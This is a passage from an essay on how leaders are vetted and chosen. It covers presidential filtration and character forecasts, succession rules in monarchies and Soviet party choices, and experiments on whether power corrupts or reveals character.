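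Mukunda's main evidence that choosing Lincoln over Seward mattered is the crisis at Fort Sumter, a federal outpost that South Carolina's militia had surrounded. Some advisers wanted Lincoln to declare war. Seward, by then his secretary of state, thought the South was bluffing and wanted to ignore it. Lincoln sent supplies, and the Confederates attacked the fort, which united a divided North. Mukunda thinks there might have been no war under President Seward.

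This is plausible, but Seward never became president, and he might have acted differently with the final responsibility. Several members of Lincoln's cabinet had also come to support supplying the fort by the end of March 1861. Lincoln's reputation also depends on what followed. If the North had lost, historians might now cite Sumter as the blunder of an inexperienced president.

A voter who accepted the theory in 1860 could have concluded only that Lincoln was a gamble. Pierce had also been a gamble when he was elected eight years earlier, and he ended up ranked among the bottom ten presidents. In *Picking Presidents*, Mukunda tries to tell good gambles from bad ones. He looks for intellectual brilliance and managerial skill, and warns against narcissism, addiction and simplistic ideologies. Theodore Roosevelt had both of the qualities Mukunda looks for, having written 12 books and run New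 York City's police and then the state government. Lincoln had only the first, because he had managed very little before he became a wartime president.

A medical check might also have excluded Lincoln. Mukunda considers the evidence that Lincoln suffered from depression clear-cut, though Whitford and Elkind doubt that Mukunda, a business professor, is the best judge of that.

### Barber's forecast for Nixon

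Mukunda studied presidents whose records historians had already judged, while James David Barber, a political scientist at Duke University, took the greater risk of publishing forecasts. In *The Presidential Character* (1972), he sorted presidents by how much energy they put into the job and whether they seemed to enjoy it. The table draws on a 1980 account of his work in VQR, a literary journal.

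| Type | Works hard | Enjoys the work | Mainly seeks | Barber's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-positive | Yes | Yes | Results | Franklin Roosevelt, Truman, Kennedy |
| Active-negative | Yes | No | Power | Wilson, Hoover, Lyndon Johnson, Nixon |
| Passive-positive | No | Yes | Affection | Taft, Harding |
| Passive-negative | No | No | To do a duty | Coolidge, Eisenhower |

Barber thought people acquire these patterns in childhood. An active-negative president has low self-esteem and makes up for it by controlling others. Admitting a mistake would mean giving up some of that control, so he clings to a failing policy, as Johnson did in Vietnam.

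Barber identified a candidate's type from the candidate's first independent political success, which for Hoover was becoming student treasurer at Stanford. Barber gave less weight to recent high office, because other posts constrain people much more than the presidency does. Mukunda, by contrast, relies on the later career, when party elites had the most opportunity to reject the candidate.

On 19 January 1969, the day before Nixon's inauguration, Barber predicted that the new president would seize on some policy or method and "pursue it in spite of its failure". He wrote that if scandal came, Nixon's "first impulse will be to hush it up", and a further crisis could follow. In June 1972, burglars working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Nixon joined in the cover-up and resigned in August 1974.

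Barber deserves credit for putting his forecast in writing before the outcome, which hardly anyone who judges future leaders does, but the forecast was less impressive than it first appears. Predicting that Nixon would try to hush up a scandal was fairly safe, since most politicians would. The prediction that he would cling to a failing policy was bolder, and George found evidence against it in Barber's own book. When protests broke out over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, Nixon backed down within days and promised to withdraw the troops in three to seven weeks. Watergate also differed from the failure Barber had described, since it grew out of secret crimes rather than stubbornness over a public policy.

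George had deeper objections to the theory. Barber seems to have built the active-negative type partly from the lives of Wilson, Hoover and Johnson, so those lives cannot also serve as evidence for it. Hoover and Johnson both eventually reversed course, which an active-negative president supposedly cannot do. Observers also disagreed about whether Nixon was unhappy in office. The White House correspondent Hugh Sidey wrote in 1972 that Nixon loved the job, and anyone who believed Sidey would have classed Nixon as active-positive and expected him to do well.

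Qualls (1977), in *Barber's Typological Analysis of Political Leaders*, re-examined Barber's earlier research on Connecticut legislators and concluded that it did not establish his idea of character either. Barber (1977), in *Comment*, called this a "nonsensical analysis". He replied that Qualls had isolated short phrases from hundreds of pages of biographical evidence and had not shown that anyone else had predicted Nixon correctly. The second point is fair, but many scholars write about every new president, and one may predict correctly by luck, so it matters how Barber's other forecasts turned out.

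### Barber's later forecasts

Barber classed George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in 1972, as active-positive, but McGovern lost, so nobody could test the forecast. He also classed Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter as active-positive. According to VQR, Carter had read Barber's book twice and told a newspaper that he hoped to prove active-positive. Carter worked hard in office but lost 44 states when he ran again in 1980. Barber could reply that he had never thought psychological health was enough to guarantee success. That is sensible, but it makes his favourable forecasts almost impossible to prove wrong.

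Barber expected Ronald Reagan to be passive-positive, an agreeable man who would rarely challenge the status quo. He was right about Reagan's manner, since Reagan was agreeable and left a great deal to his staff. But he was mostly wrong about what Reagan would do in office. Reagan cut taxes, built up the armed forces and changed the direction of his party.

John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, later applied the scheme to other presidents. In *Predicting Presidential Performance* (2004), he asked whether George W. Bush was active-negative, and by *Predicting Donald Trump’s Presidency* (2017) he had put both Bush and Trump in that group. He described the presidencies of active-negatives as failures, but his list includes Wilson, whom Mukunda's ranking places in the top ten. Such disagreement among scholars about who failed makes a forecast of failure hard to score.

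### Filtering does not select for good character

Nixon was a filtered president by Mukunda's rule. He had spent six years in Congress and eight as vice-president, and his party had known him for more than two decades. His election suggests that filtration does not reliably remove dishonest people.

According to the theory, filtration makes a leader resemble the other people whom the elites would have accepted, and how good those people are depends on what the elites want. In *Picking Presidents*, Mukunda gives the example of James Buchanan, the second most filtered person ever elected president, whom most historians consider the worst. The Democrats of the 1850s required a two-thirds majority for the nomination, so Southern delegates had a veto, and they used it to insist on someone who would protect slavery. Buchanan had done so throughout his career and continued to do so as president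 until Southern states began to secede.

Mukunda concludes that filtered leaders are usually a good choice unless the system that picks them is broken. The exception is convincing for Buchanan, but unless broken systems can be identified in advance, it could be used to explain away any filtered president's failure.

Long observation may still screen out some people of bad character. Mukunda points out that narcissists impress people at first and wear them out later, so colleagues of 20 years are harder to fool than voters in a single campaign. But the colleagues also have to object to what they see, and they may overlook a lot in someone who wins elections.

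Mukunda told NPR that gambling on an unfiltered leader makes sense when things can hardly get worse, as in Britain in 1940. A country with nuclear weapons is almost never in that position. In his figures, 8 of 19 unfiltered presidents ranked in the bottom ten, compared with 2 of 21 filtered ones. Those rankings don't measure the risk of nuclear war, but they give a cautious voter some reason to prefer the filtered candidate in ordinary times.

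Even careful filtering can test a candidate only for the office as elites understand it. In July 1944, Democratic leaders who did not expect Franklin Roosevelt to survive a fourth term set out to replace his vice-president, Henry Wallace, with Truman, a senator they knew and trusted. They nearly failed. According to Mukunda, a senator was one step from the podium, about to nominate Wallace, when they shut down the session by claiming a fire code violation. Little more than a year later, Truman was president and the United States had dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. Hardly any of the people who chose him can have known that the government was building such a weapon.

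## How have regimes chosen and tested successors?

The Democrats who put Truman on the ticket in 1944 were in effect choosing the next president. Monarchs and ruling parties choose successors more openly. Some monarchies leave the choice to birth, so nobody judges the heir. Some rulers take on an heir as an apprentice and watch him work. In one-party states, a committee of senior colleagues usually picks someone whose career its members have followed for years. The largest body of evidence on the subject favours birth, at least for keeping the peace, even though the other methods give selectors more knowledge of the candidate.

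### Letting birth decide

Under primogeniture, the ruler's eldest son inherits, whatever he is like. Courtiers may learn a lot about him as he grows up, but they cannot act on it without rebelling. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) compares this rule with two others, using 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In elective monarchies, a small elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. In some states, mostly Slavic, the crown went to the ruler's brothers in order of age before it passed to the next generation.

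Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if opponents at home murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Brother succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign, in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap between ruler and successor, in years | 22 | 15 | 10 |

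These figures amount to roughly one deposition every 135 years under primogeniture, every 25 years under election and every 16 years under brother succession.

Part of the gap has other causes, since it shrank when Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, as well as the date. After these adjustments, a king's risk of being deposed at any given point in his reign was still about 63% lower under primogeniture than under election. Within the same state, the risk was about two-thirds lower during periods of primogeniture than during periods of election. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2000), in *The Constitutional Economics of Autocratic Succession*, found a similar pattern in Denmark, where coups became rarer after succession became automatically hereditary.

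Cause and effect may still run the other way, because a king probably had to be secure in power before he could make his nobles accept his son as heir in advance. Comparing periods within one state does not remove this problem, since a dynasty may have grown strong first and changed the law afterwards. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a succession law only if somebody had inherited under it and survived his first year on the throne. This leaves out laws that failed immediately, which probably biases the comparison in favour of whichever rule a state adopted later, usually primogeniture.

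Still, a rule that does no vetting might win because it makes clear in advance who the heir is. When a king has no obvious heir, each noble has to guess who will succeed him and may lose his lands or his life if he guesses wrong, so he starts arming and making deals while the king is still alive. The possible heirs have even more reason to fight, because whoever wins is likely to imprison or kill the others. If the eldest son always inherits, the next king may be a fool, but everyone knows that everyone else expects him to be king. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how often successions in Europe led to war at home and abroad.

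Suppose that choosing the ablest candidate instead of the eldest son improves the next reign, but the contest to choose him raises the chance of civil war. The contest is worth holding only if the improvement is greater than the added chance of war multiplied by the harm a war would do. If the contest adds 30 percentage points to the chance of war, and a war does ten times as much harm as a better king does good, the expected harm is three times the benefit. To justify the contest, vetting would have to be extremely good or the contest much safer.

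Kokkonen and Sundell measured how long kings kept their thrones, not how well they ruled, so a tyrant who reigned until his natural death counts as a success. They quote Rousseau's complaint that people had "preferred the risk of having children, monstrosities, or imbeciles as rulers" to disputes over who would make a good king. The risk seems to have been real. At first, foreign enemies were more likely to depose kings in states with primogeniture, perhaps because election and brother succession tended to produce grown men who could lead an army. After two or three centuries, primogeniture had become an advantage. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, ten survived to 1800 and invaders conquered only one, Mallorca. All 11 states that kept to election or brother succession lost their independence, nine of them by conquest.

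### The crown prince problem

A ruler who wants to test an heir has to name him and give him some power, and both are dangerous. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown prince problem in 1952. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the idea in 1987, observing that formally naming a successor gives him a strong motive to kill the dictator and a fair chance of getting away with it (quoted in Li, Yu and Zhang, *Successor's Dillemma*, 2015).

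Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, models the relationship mathematically. In a stripped-down version, an heir gains R if he takes the throne and loses b if he fails, since failed heirs tend to come to a bad end. Let S be his chance of winning if he rebels today, and q his chance of inheriting if he waits. His expected payoffs are:

rebelling: SR − (1 − S)b

waiting: qR − (1 − q)b

Rebelling is better whenever S is greater than q, however large the prize or the penalty. An heir with a 40% chance of winning a coup should therefore wait if he is 80% sure of inheriting. But if the ruler begins to favour a cousin, and the heir comes to think that his chance of inheriting is only 30%, he should rebel at once, although he will probably lose. (An impatient heir will rebel a little sooner, because waiting delays the prize.)

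The ruler knows this too. If he thinks the heir is getting too strong, he is tempted to remove him, which lowers q and gives the heir more reason to strike first. Zhou concludes that the two may fight because they fear each other, even if the heir isn't greedy. The danger is greatest in the middle of their relationship, because at the start the heir is too weak to be a threat and near the end the ruler has little to gain from replacing him. The heir has good reason to be afraid, since of the 27 Chinese crown princes Zhou counts as having lost their titles since 221 BC, 21 were executed by the ruler who demoted them or by the next one.

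All this makes the apprenticeship an unreliable test. Much of the time, the heir's safest course is to avoid attention, so the ruler cannot tell whether a modest, obedient deputy is sincere or just careful. Li and colleagues give the example of Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, who named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. Juan Carlos promised to preserve the regime and made no attempt to take over early. Soon after Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos began turning Spain into a democracy. Most people are glad that Franco misjudged him, but Franco had observed his heir for six years without detecting that he would not preserve the regime.

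The ruler also has a motive to pick someone weak, as the political scientist Ryan Kennedy argued in 2008. A mediocrity with no following is less likely to stage a coup, but he is also less likely to hold on to power once he succeeds. In Zhou's model, an heir's chance of a successful takeover rises with the power he has already built up. Some rulers try to solve this problem by choosing a son and then strengthening his position. Hafez al-Assad, for instance, spent six years gathering popular support in Syria for his son Bashar. Such preparation makes the succession safer but doesn't test the heir, because the ruler has already chosen him.

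Tullock thought primogeniture made an heir less likely to overthrow the ruler, because a son can usually expect to outlive his father, while a brother close to the ruler's age may die first if he waits. Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were between four and six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. This fits Tullock's argument, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because rebels who overthrow a king are unlikely to crown his son.

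### Yao and Shun

The best-known story of a ruler who tested his heir thoroughly comes from the Chinese classics. In James Legge's translation of the *Book of Documents*, reproduced by Chinese Notes, the emperor Yao looked for someone to govern after 70 years on the throne. A courtier suggested Yao's son, but Yao rejected him as insincere and quarrelsome. Another proposed the minister of works, who had recently done well. Yao replied that "when unemployed, he can talk; but when employed, his actions turn out differently".

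Yao also needed someone to control a great flood. The court proposed Gun, but Yao objected that he disobeyed orders and harmed his colleagues. The chief minister answered, "Try him, and then you can have done with him." Yao gave way, and Gun worked for nine years without success. The minister assumed that a trial would do little harm because the ruler could always end it, but the people suffered from floods for the nine years this one lasted.

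Emperor Yao's courtiers recommended a commoner named Shun for the throne. Shun's father was unprincipled, his stepmother insincere and his half-brother arrogant, but he had lived in peace with them and improved their behaviour. Yao married two of his daughters to Shun to see how he would treat them. Then, according to the Chinese Text Project's *Canon of Shun*, Yao put him in charge of moral instruction, then of the government departments, then of receiving visiting princes. He also sent Shun into wild country at the foot of the mountains, where Shun did not lose his way in a storm. After three years Yao offered him the throne. Shun tried to decline in favour of someone worthier, but took over the emperor's duties, and Yao lived for another 28 years.

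The story of Shun's tests is legend. Legge, in *Text of Confucianism Part 01*, concluded that the oldest chapters contain tales about Yao and Shun rather than their history. Kern (2017), in *Language and the Ideology of Kingship in the “Canon of Yao”*, reads the accounts of the two men as different ideological views of what a king should be. Later Chinese writers treated Shun as a model ruler, so his passing every test is unsurprising and is not evidence that the tests worked.

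Yao's tests were still shrewd. Shun's patience with his family was useful evidence because he had shown it before he could hope for the throne. The marriages gave Yao two observers who would see Shun off duty. The offices varied enough that a man with only one talent would have failed at some of them, and each gave Shun more responsibility for other people than he had held before. But the story avoids the crown prince problem only by making Shun reluctant to rule, and a ruler has no reliable way to tell a reluctant heir from one who is hiding his ambition.

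### Lenin's letter about Stalin

Party committees have a different advantage, because several people have known the candidate for years and can compare notes. Two famous cases from the Soviet Communist Party test how much that helps.

In late December 1922, while seriously ill, Lenin dictated his opinion of six colleagues in *Letter to the Congress* (Lenin, 1922). Stalin had been the party's general secretary since April. Lenin wrote that the post had given Stalin unlimited authority, and that he was "not sure whether he will always be capable of using that authority" with enough caution. On 4 January 1923, Lenin added a postscript saying that Stalin was too rude, a fault tolerable among ordinary comrades but not in a general secretary, and that the party should find a way to remove him from the post.

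Lenin had known Stalin since 1905, and he wrote his forecast before most of the outcome. He was right that Stalin would misuse the post and that Stalin and Trotsky might split the party. By 1929 Stalin had driven Trotsky out of the country. But Lenin badly underestimated how far Stalin would go. His letter complained about Stalin's manners, which he admitted might look like a negligible detail. By 1940 Stalin had brought about the deaths of the other five men in the letter.

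The warning also came too late to count as vetting. Lenin had worked with Stalin for years without objecting to his promotion, and he called for his removal only after seeing him in the job for some months. By then the party could no longer simply choose someone else. According to the introduction to another translation, *Lenin's Testament* (1922), the Central Committee heard the letter in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who then ran the party together, kept the party congress from taking it up. Nikita Khrushchev revealed it to a later congress three decades afterward.

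The letter was hard to act on even for someone who believed it. Lenin criticised Trotsky for excessive self-assurance and found fault with the other leaders too. He named no replacement for Stalin, asking only for someone like him who was more tolerant, loyal and polite. He mainly proposed enlarging the Central Committee to between 50 and 100 members, so that quarrels among a few leaders would matter less. This was a sensible attempt to depend less on anyone's character, but Stalin's office handled party appointments, so he could help choose the new members.

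### The choice of Gorbachev

Konstantin Chernenko, the Soviet leader, died on the evening of 10 March 1985. The Politburo, the party's top committee, met the next day and chose Mikhail Gorbachev. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1985) gives the minutes, so readers can compare what the members said they expected with what they got.

They had a long record by which to judge Gorbachev. He had run the Stavropol region for nine years and worked in Moscow for seven. He had also helped run the country. Krechetnikov (2005) recounts that Chernenko made Gorbachev his unofficial deputy, to chair Politburo meetings when Chernenko was too ill to attend. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, cited this experience when he proposed Gorbachev, and said the work took knowledge and stamina.

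The speakers praised Gorbachev's energy, his grasp of economics and his willingness to listen, and several liked his taste for new ideas. They also expected unity and continuity. Grigory Romanov was sure that Gorbachev would "fully ensure the continuity of our party leadership". Konstantin Rusakov told him, "just stay the same as you are now, and everything will go well". Gorbachev promised to look for new solutions but added, "We should not change our policy."

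Romanov was out of the leadership within four months. The official reason was his health, but The Press' *Gorbachev man in Soviet Cabinet* (1985) reported that Western diplomats had no doubt somebody had asked him to go. Gorbachev radically changed Soviet society and foreign policy over six years, according to HISTORY.com's *Mikhail Gorbachev picked to succeed Konstantin Chernenko* (2009). He let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, the party gave up its monopoly on power, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed.

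The Politburo had therefore described Gorbachev's temperament accurately, since he was energetic and did like new ideas, but it had described his policies very badly. The members do not seem to have asked what he might do once he could replace the people who used to restrain him. They could not have learned this from his year as deputy, because he had every reason to be agreeable while Chernenko or the committee could overrule him. One member, Mikhail Solomentsev, praised his tact.

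The minutes are poor evidence of what the members privately thought. Gorbachev chaired the meeting that chose him, and Viktor Grishin, once a possible rival, remarked that they had more or less settled the matter the night before by putting Gorbachev in charge of the funeral. Anyone with doubts had good reason not to voice them in front of the man about to lead them. The official press is no better as evidence. DAZ (1985), a Soviet newspaper in German, presented the choice as proof of complete continuity. But outsiders with no need to flatter Gorbachev also wrongly expected continuity. Kroeger, in *Politburo's youngest member advanced swiftly to the top*, quotes an observer who thought Gorbachev would not "make a fundamental difference".

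Gorbachev may have hidden his intentions or formed them in office. He first tried to speed up the economy and turned to far-reaching political reform about two years later, which suggests that he changed his mind at least in part. Either way, leader filtration theory predicts that a man with his career would govern much as his colleagues would have.

It may also have mattered that nobody senior was left to hold Gorbachev back. His last three predecessors had all died within two and a half years of one another, whereas Yao supposedly watched Shun govern for 28 years. *In the shadows of great men*, a study of autocracies around the world, found that new leaders are less able to hire and fire top officials on their own when influential former leaders are still around.

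### Famous cases and ordinary ones

A list of famous successors makes selectors look worse than they are, because people remember those who did things their party had not expected, such as Stalin and Gorbachev. In February 1984 the Politburo chose Chernenko, an elderly loyalist who was unlikely to change much. He changed very little, but people rarely cite his selection as a correct forecast. The cases of Stalin and Gorbachev show that colleagues who have known a man for years can still be badly wrong about him, but not how often this happens.

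Kokkonen and Sundell avoided this problem by including forgotten kings as well as famous ones. Researchers have since assembled similar data on modern dictatorships. The abstract in New Economic School's *Anne Meng presented her paper* covers successions from 1946 to 2015. Meng found that hereditary succession had become extremely rare and that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful handover. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) argues that constitutional rules on succession matter more, because they protect the ruler from coups and strengthen the chosen successor.

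Sharman's study of 2,400 yearly observations from 103 countries gives a reason for caution about such findings. Autocracies in the study were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk of a coup was high. If rulers name successors mainly when they already feel safe, countries with named successors will look stable even if naming one does nothing to stabilize them.

Even a firmer result would not settle whether party committees are good judges of character, because Meng, like Kokkonen and Sundell, studied whether power changed hands peacefully. The choice of Gorbachev was a complete success by that standard, even though the party lost power under him.

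## Does power change people, or reveal what they were?

As with Gorbachev, it is unclear whether most rulers who surprised the people who chose them hid their intentions or formed them in office. The Victorian historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt". Robert Caro, Lyndon Johnson's biographer, thinks power always reveals what people were, because those who no longer need others' approval can do what they wanted to do all along.

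A good enough check could find the bad candidates in advance if power reveals character, as Caro argued. But if power changes people, as Acton argued, even a perfect check could only show what someone was like before the job changed them.

### What each idea predicts

Suppose researchers measure people's honesty, then hand out power at random and count how often each person misuses it. Let H be the honesty score, with zero for an average person, P the amount of power and Y the amount of misconduct:

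Y = a − bH + cP − dHP

Here b is how much honesty reduces misconduct among people without power, and c is how much power increases the misconduct of an average person. The important term is d, how much more the honesty score matters as power grows. If power reveals character, d should be positive, because power lets dishonest people act on a disposition they already had. If power changes people so much that their old character stops mattering, d should be negative. If d is zero and c is large, power makes everyone worse by about the same amount.

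The invented figures below show the share of people who would abuse their position in each case.

| | High scorers, little power | Low scorers, little power | High scorers, great power | Low scorers, great power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reveals character | 5% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Power makes everyone worse | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Power overrides character | 5% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

An honesty test would nearly solve the problem of vetting if power only revealed character, but would be useless if power overrode it. If power made everyone worse, the test would still identify the better candidates, but a third of those chosen would go on to abuse their position.

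Real data are hard to interpret. A vetting score may fail to predict misconduct because power changed people, because the questionnaire was bad, or because the applicants lied. A rise in misconduct after people gain power doesn't prove that their character changed, since power also brings new opportunities. A cashier who would never steal $10 but would steal $100,000 could become a bank manager and start stealing without any change in character.

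### The approach and inhibition theory

The most influential psychological theory of power comes from *Power, Approach and Inhibition*, a 2000 working paper by Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, published in a journal in 2003. The theory starts from the idea that people have one mental system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. Powerful people have more money, comfort and praise within reach, and others can seldom punish them, so the reward system dominates. They feel better, notice opportunities, judge quickly and act on impulse. People with little power depend on others who can hurt them, so they feel worse, watch for threats, pay attention to what others want, think carefully and hold back.

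By this theory, someone applying for a clearance or a promotion will be careful and considerate during vetting because they depend on the examiners, and they may become less so after they get the job. This can happen without deliberate concealment, since the candidate may sincerely believe that their careful behavior reflects their real character.

The theory does not settle whether power changes people or reveals what they were. Losing their inhibitions could lead people to act on wishes they already had, but years of attending to rewards and ignoring others could also give them new ones. In their research review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) write in a single sentence that power can profoundly change the holder and that it gives people freedom to express themselves.

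### Experiments in which power brought out differences

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power*, used questionnaires to identify two groups of students. "Communal" students tended to look after other people's needs without keeping count, while "exchange" students expected a fair return for what they gave. In one experiment, each student sat in either the professor's chair or the visitor's chair in a professor's office. The student then chose some tasks from a list and left the rest for another participant, who was running late. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work and exchange students took less.

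DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues found a similar split in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured "moral identity", which is how important traits such as being caring and fair are to someone's sense of self. In a survey of 173 working adults, those who felt powerful behaved more selfishly at work only if their moral identity was weak.

They then ran an experiment on 102 students. Half wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and the others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about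 5.5.

The revealing hypothesis predicts almost exactly this result. Moral identity made no difference in the control group and a two-point difference in the other, so d is positive. The result is also a problem for anyone who relies on past conduct, because a vetter who watched these students on an ordinary day would have seen no difference between them. Only their questionnaire answers distinguished them, and a job applicant would have an obvious reason to claim that fairness mattered a great deal.

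However, the chair and the essay only made people think about power, without giving them much of it. Chen's students could all choose their tasks, whichever chair they sat in, and the students in the points experiment could all take the same amount.

### Leaders who set their own pay

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students at a Swiss business school real control over other students' money. In the first of two experiments, they appointed 162 leaders at random, and each leader made one anonymous decision about pay. If the leader did nothing, the leader received 220 points and each follower received 190. Leaders could instead give up 10 of their own points to raise the followers' pay. They could also add 50 points to their own pay by taking 60 from the followers, which left the group with less overall.

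Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders could also choose a fourth, very selfish option, which raised their own points by 150 and lowered the followers' by 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish or very selfish option.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The second experiment is closer to real vetting, because the researchers tested the 168 leaders before giving them power. Several weeks earlier, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. On the day of the experiment, they played a game that measured how selfish they were, then said which option a responsible leader should choose. Only 3% of all participants named the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone.

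Each leader then made 15 decisions in three stages of five, starting with one follower. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and in the third they also received the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and the original options throughout.

Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not be selfish, 47% of those with little power kept to this throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39% in the high-power group, while it stayed between 13% and 15% in the low-power group. Most of the rise came with the very selfish option, and the effect of the extra followers alone was borderline.

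More than half of the leaders with little power also broke the standard they had endorsed. Saying what a responsible leader should do is easy, and it turned out to be weak evidence of what the speaker would do with other people's money.

The honesty questionnaire did better. Honest students made fewer selfish decisions in the first stage, and the game that measured selfishness also predicted those decisions. But honesty did not detectably slow the increase in selfish decisions as leaders gained power. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty "did not shield leaders" from corruption. That is true of the increase, but honest leaders started out less selfish, so they may still have behaved better than dishonest leaders once both had power. The result looks most like the middle row of the first table, where power makes everyone worse but the test keeps some value. With only 72 powerful leaders,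 though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in how fast the two groups got worse.

Testosterone, measured from saliva, did predict who would get worse. Power increased selfish decisions more than twice as steeply among leaders with high levels as among those with low levels. So people may differ in how much power changes them, as well as in how they behave without it. A vetter would need to measure how susceptible a candidate is to that change, which an honesty score may not capture.

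### Did the leaders change, or only their opportunities?

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A leader can take an amount x, and each unit taken adds l to his pay. If he takes more than a socially acceptable amount n, each further unit causes him a psychological cost θ:

U = L + lx − θ × max(x − n, 0)

A leader starts with a value, l, and will break the norm if l is greater than a threshold, θ. The researchers assume that θ falls as power grows, so that a powerful leader feels less guilt about the same act. That would be a real change in the person.

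But the leaders might have behaved as they did even if their consciences had stayed the same. Suppose that breaking the rule at all feels as bad to one student as losing 100 points. She will refuse the selfish option, which earns her 50 points, and accept the very selfish one, which earns her 150. She accepts because the reward is larger, though she is as averse to breaking the rule as she was before the experiment.

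The extra followers create a similar ambiguity. The researchers kept the total harm constant, so in the second experiment the selfish option took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Some people who would not take most of one person's pay may be willing to take a smaller share from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that politicians who raid the treasury also take only a little from each citizen.

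A better test would keep the leader's options for treating one follower exactly the same while adding power over other people. If the leader then treated the original follower worse, the new opportunities could not explain it. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues came closer to this test by also asking leaders to reason about moral problems. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way, even though the problems had nothing to do with the payouts. This is some evidence that power changed them, but the change appeared within a single experiment and may have faded just as quickly.

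### Which results have held up?

Giurge and colleagues also varied the numbers of followers and payout options, and again found that leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. Two separate teams using real money have therefore found evidence that people take more when they have more payout options.

Other findings in this literature have fared worse in replications. Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that power makes people less likely to see things from someone else's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat this, which failed. That attempt was part of Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments. In another well-known study, Piff and colleagues found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. *Social status and unethical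 behavior* describes two large repeats of that fieldwork, with plans registered in advance, which found no such link. Piff and colleagues studied wealth and class, not power over others, but Bendahan and colleagues had cited both their finding and Galinsky's as reasons to expect that power corrupts.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of Chen's experiments or the moral identity experiment. A related claim, that people's cultural outlook affects whether they associate power with helping others, failed the one test listed in FORRT's *Culture and concepts of power*.

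There is also reason to doubt the method. Priming means using a cue, such as a professor's chair, to influence people without their noticing. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of priming studies. Twelve of the 18 that involved one of the original researchers succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. This casts most doubt on the chair experiment. Writing an essay about having power is a more deliberate exercise, but participants may guess what the researcher expects of them.

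Many power experiments also lack a neutral group, a problem that *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues) examines. Without one, a difference between people who feel powerful and people who feel powerless may come entirely from the effects of feeling powerless. In that case, gaining power might do little to change someone who didn't feel powerless before.

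The evidence that power reveals character is neater but less reliable than the evidence that it changes conduct. It comes mostly from small experiments with imaginary power. In the experiments with real payouts, conduct got worse even among people who scored well for honesty.

### Who wants the job?

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would be powerful. In real life people apply, campaign and scheme for power, so a corrupt official may have been corrupt before taking the job and wanted it for that reason.

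Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year university students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. The researchers couldn't check individual rolls, but they could estimate from the totals how much cheating went on. Honest totals would average 147, and only about one honest student in 100 would exceed 172. More than a third of the students reported totals that high. Students with high totals were more likely to say they wanted a government job.

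Hanna and Wang gave the same dice task to 165 government nurses to find out whether it measured anything important. Nurses who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Cheating for small sums in a short task was therefore related to cheating an employer, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect dishonesty in advance. Students' stated attitudes to corruption did not reliably predict who wanted a government job.

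But the nurses were already in their posts when they rolled the dice. Perhaps dishonest people became absent nurses, or perhaps working where absence went unpunished made nurses more relaxed about cheating. Testing nurses before they were hired could separate these explanations. The students had not yet worked for the government, so the job cannot have corrupted them, but wanting a government job doesn't mean they would get one or abuse it.

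The dice task would also be a poor way to screen applicants. A student who adds 10 points to an honest total will usually look no different from a lucky one. The task is informative because the people taking it have little reason to pretend to be honest. If a government announced that it would reject applicants with suspicious totals, applicants would report modest ones.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar dice experiment in Denmark and got the opposite result. Students who cheated less were more likely to want public jobs. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where they could expect to earn more. The researchers concluded that raising public pay in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

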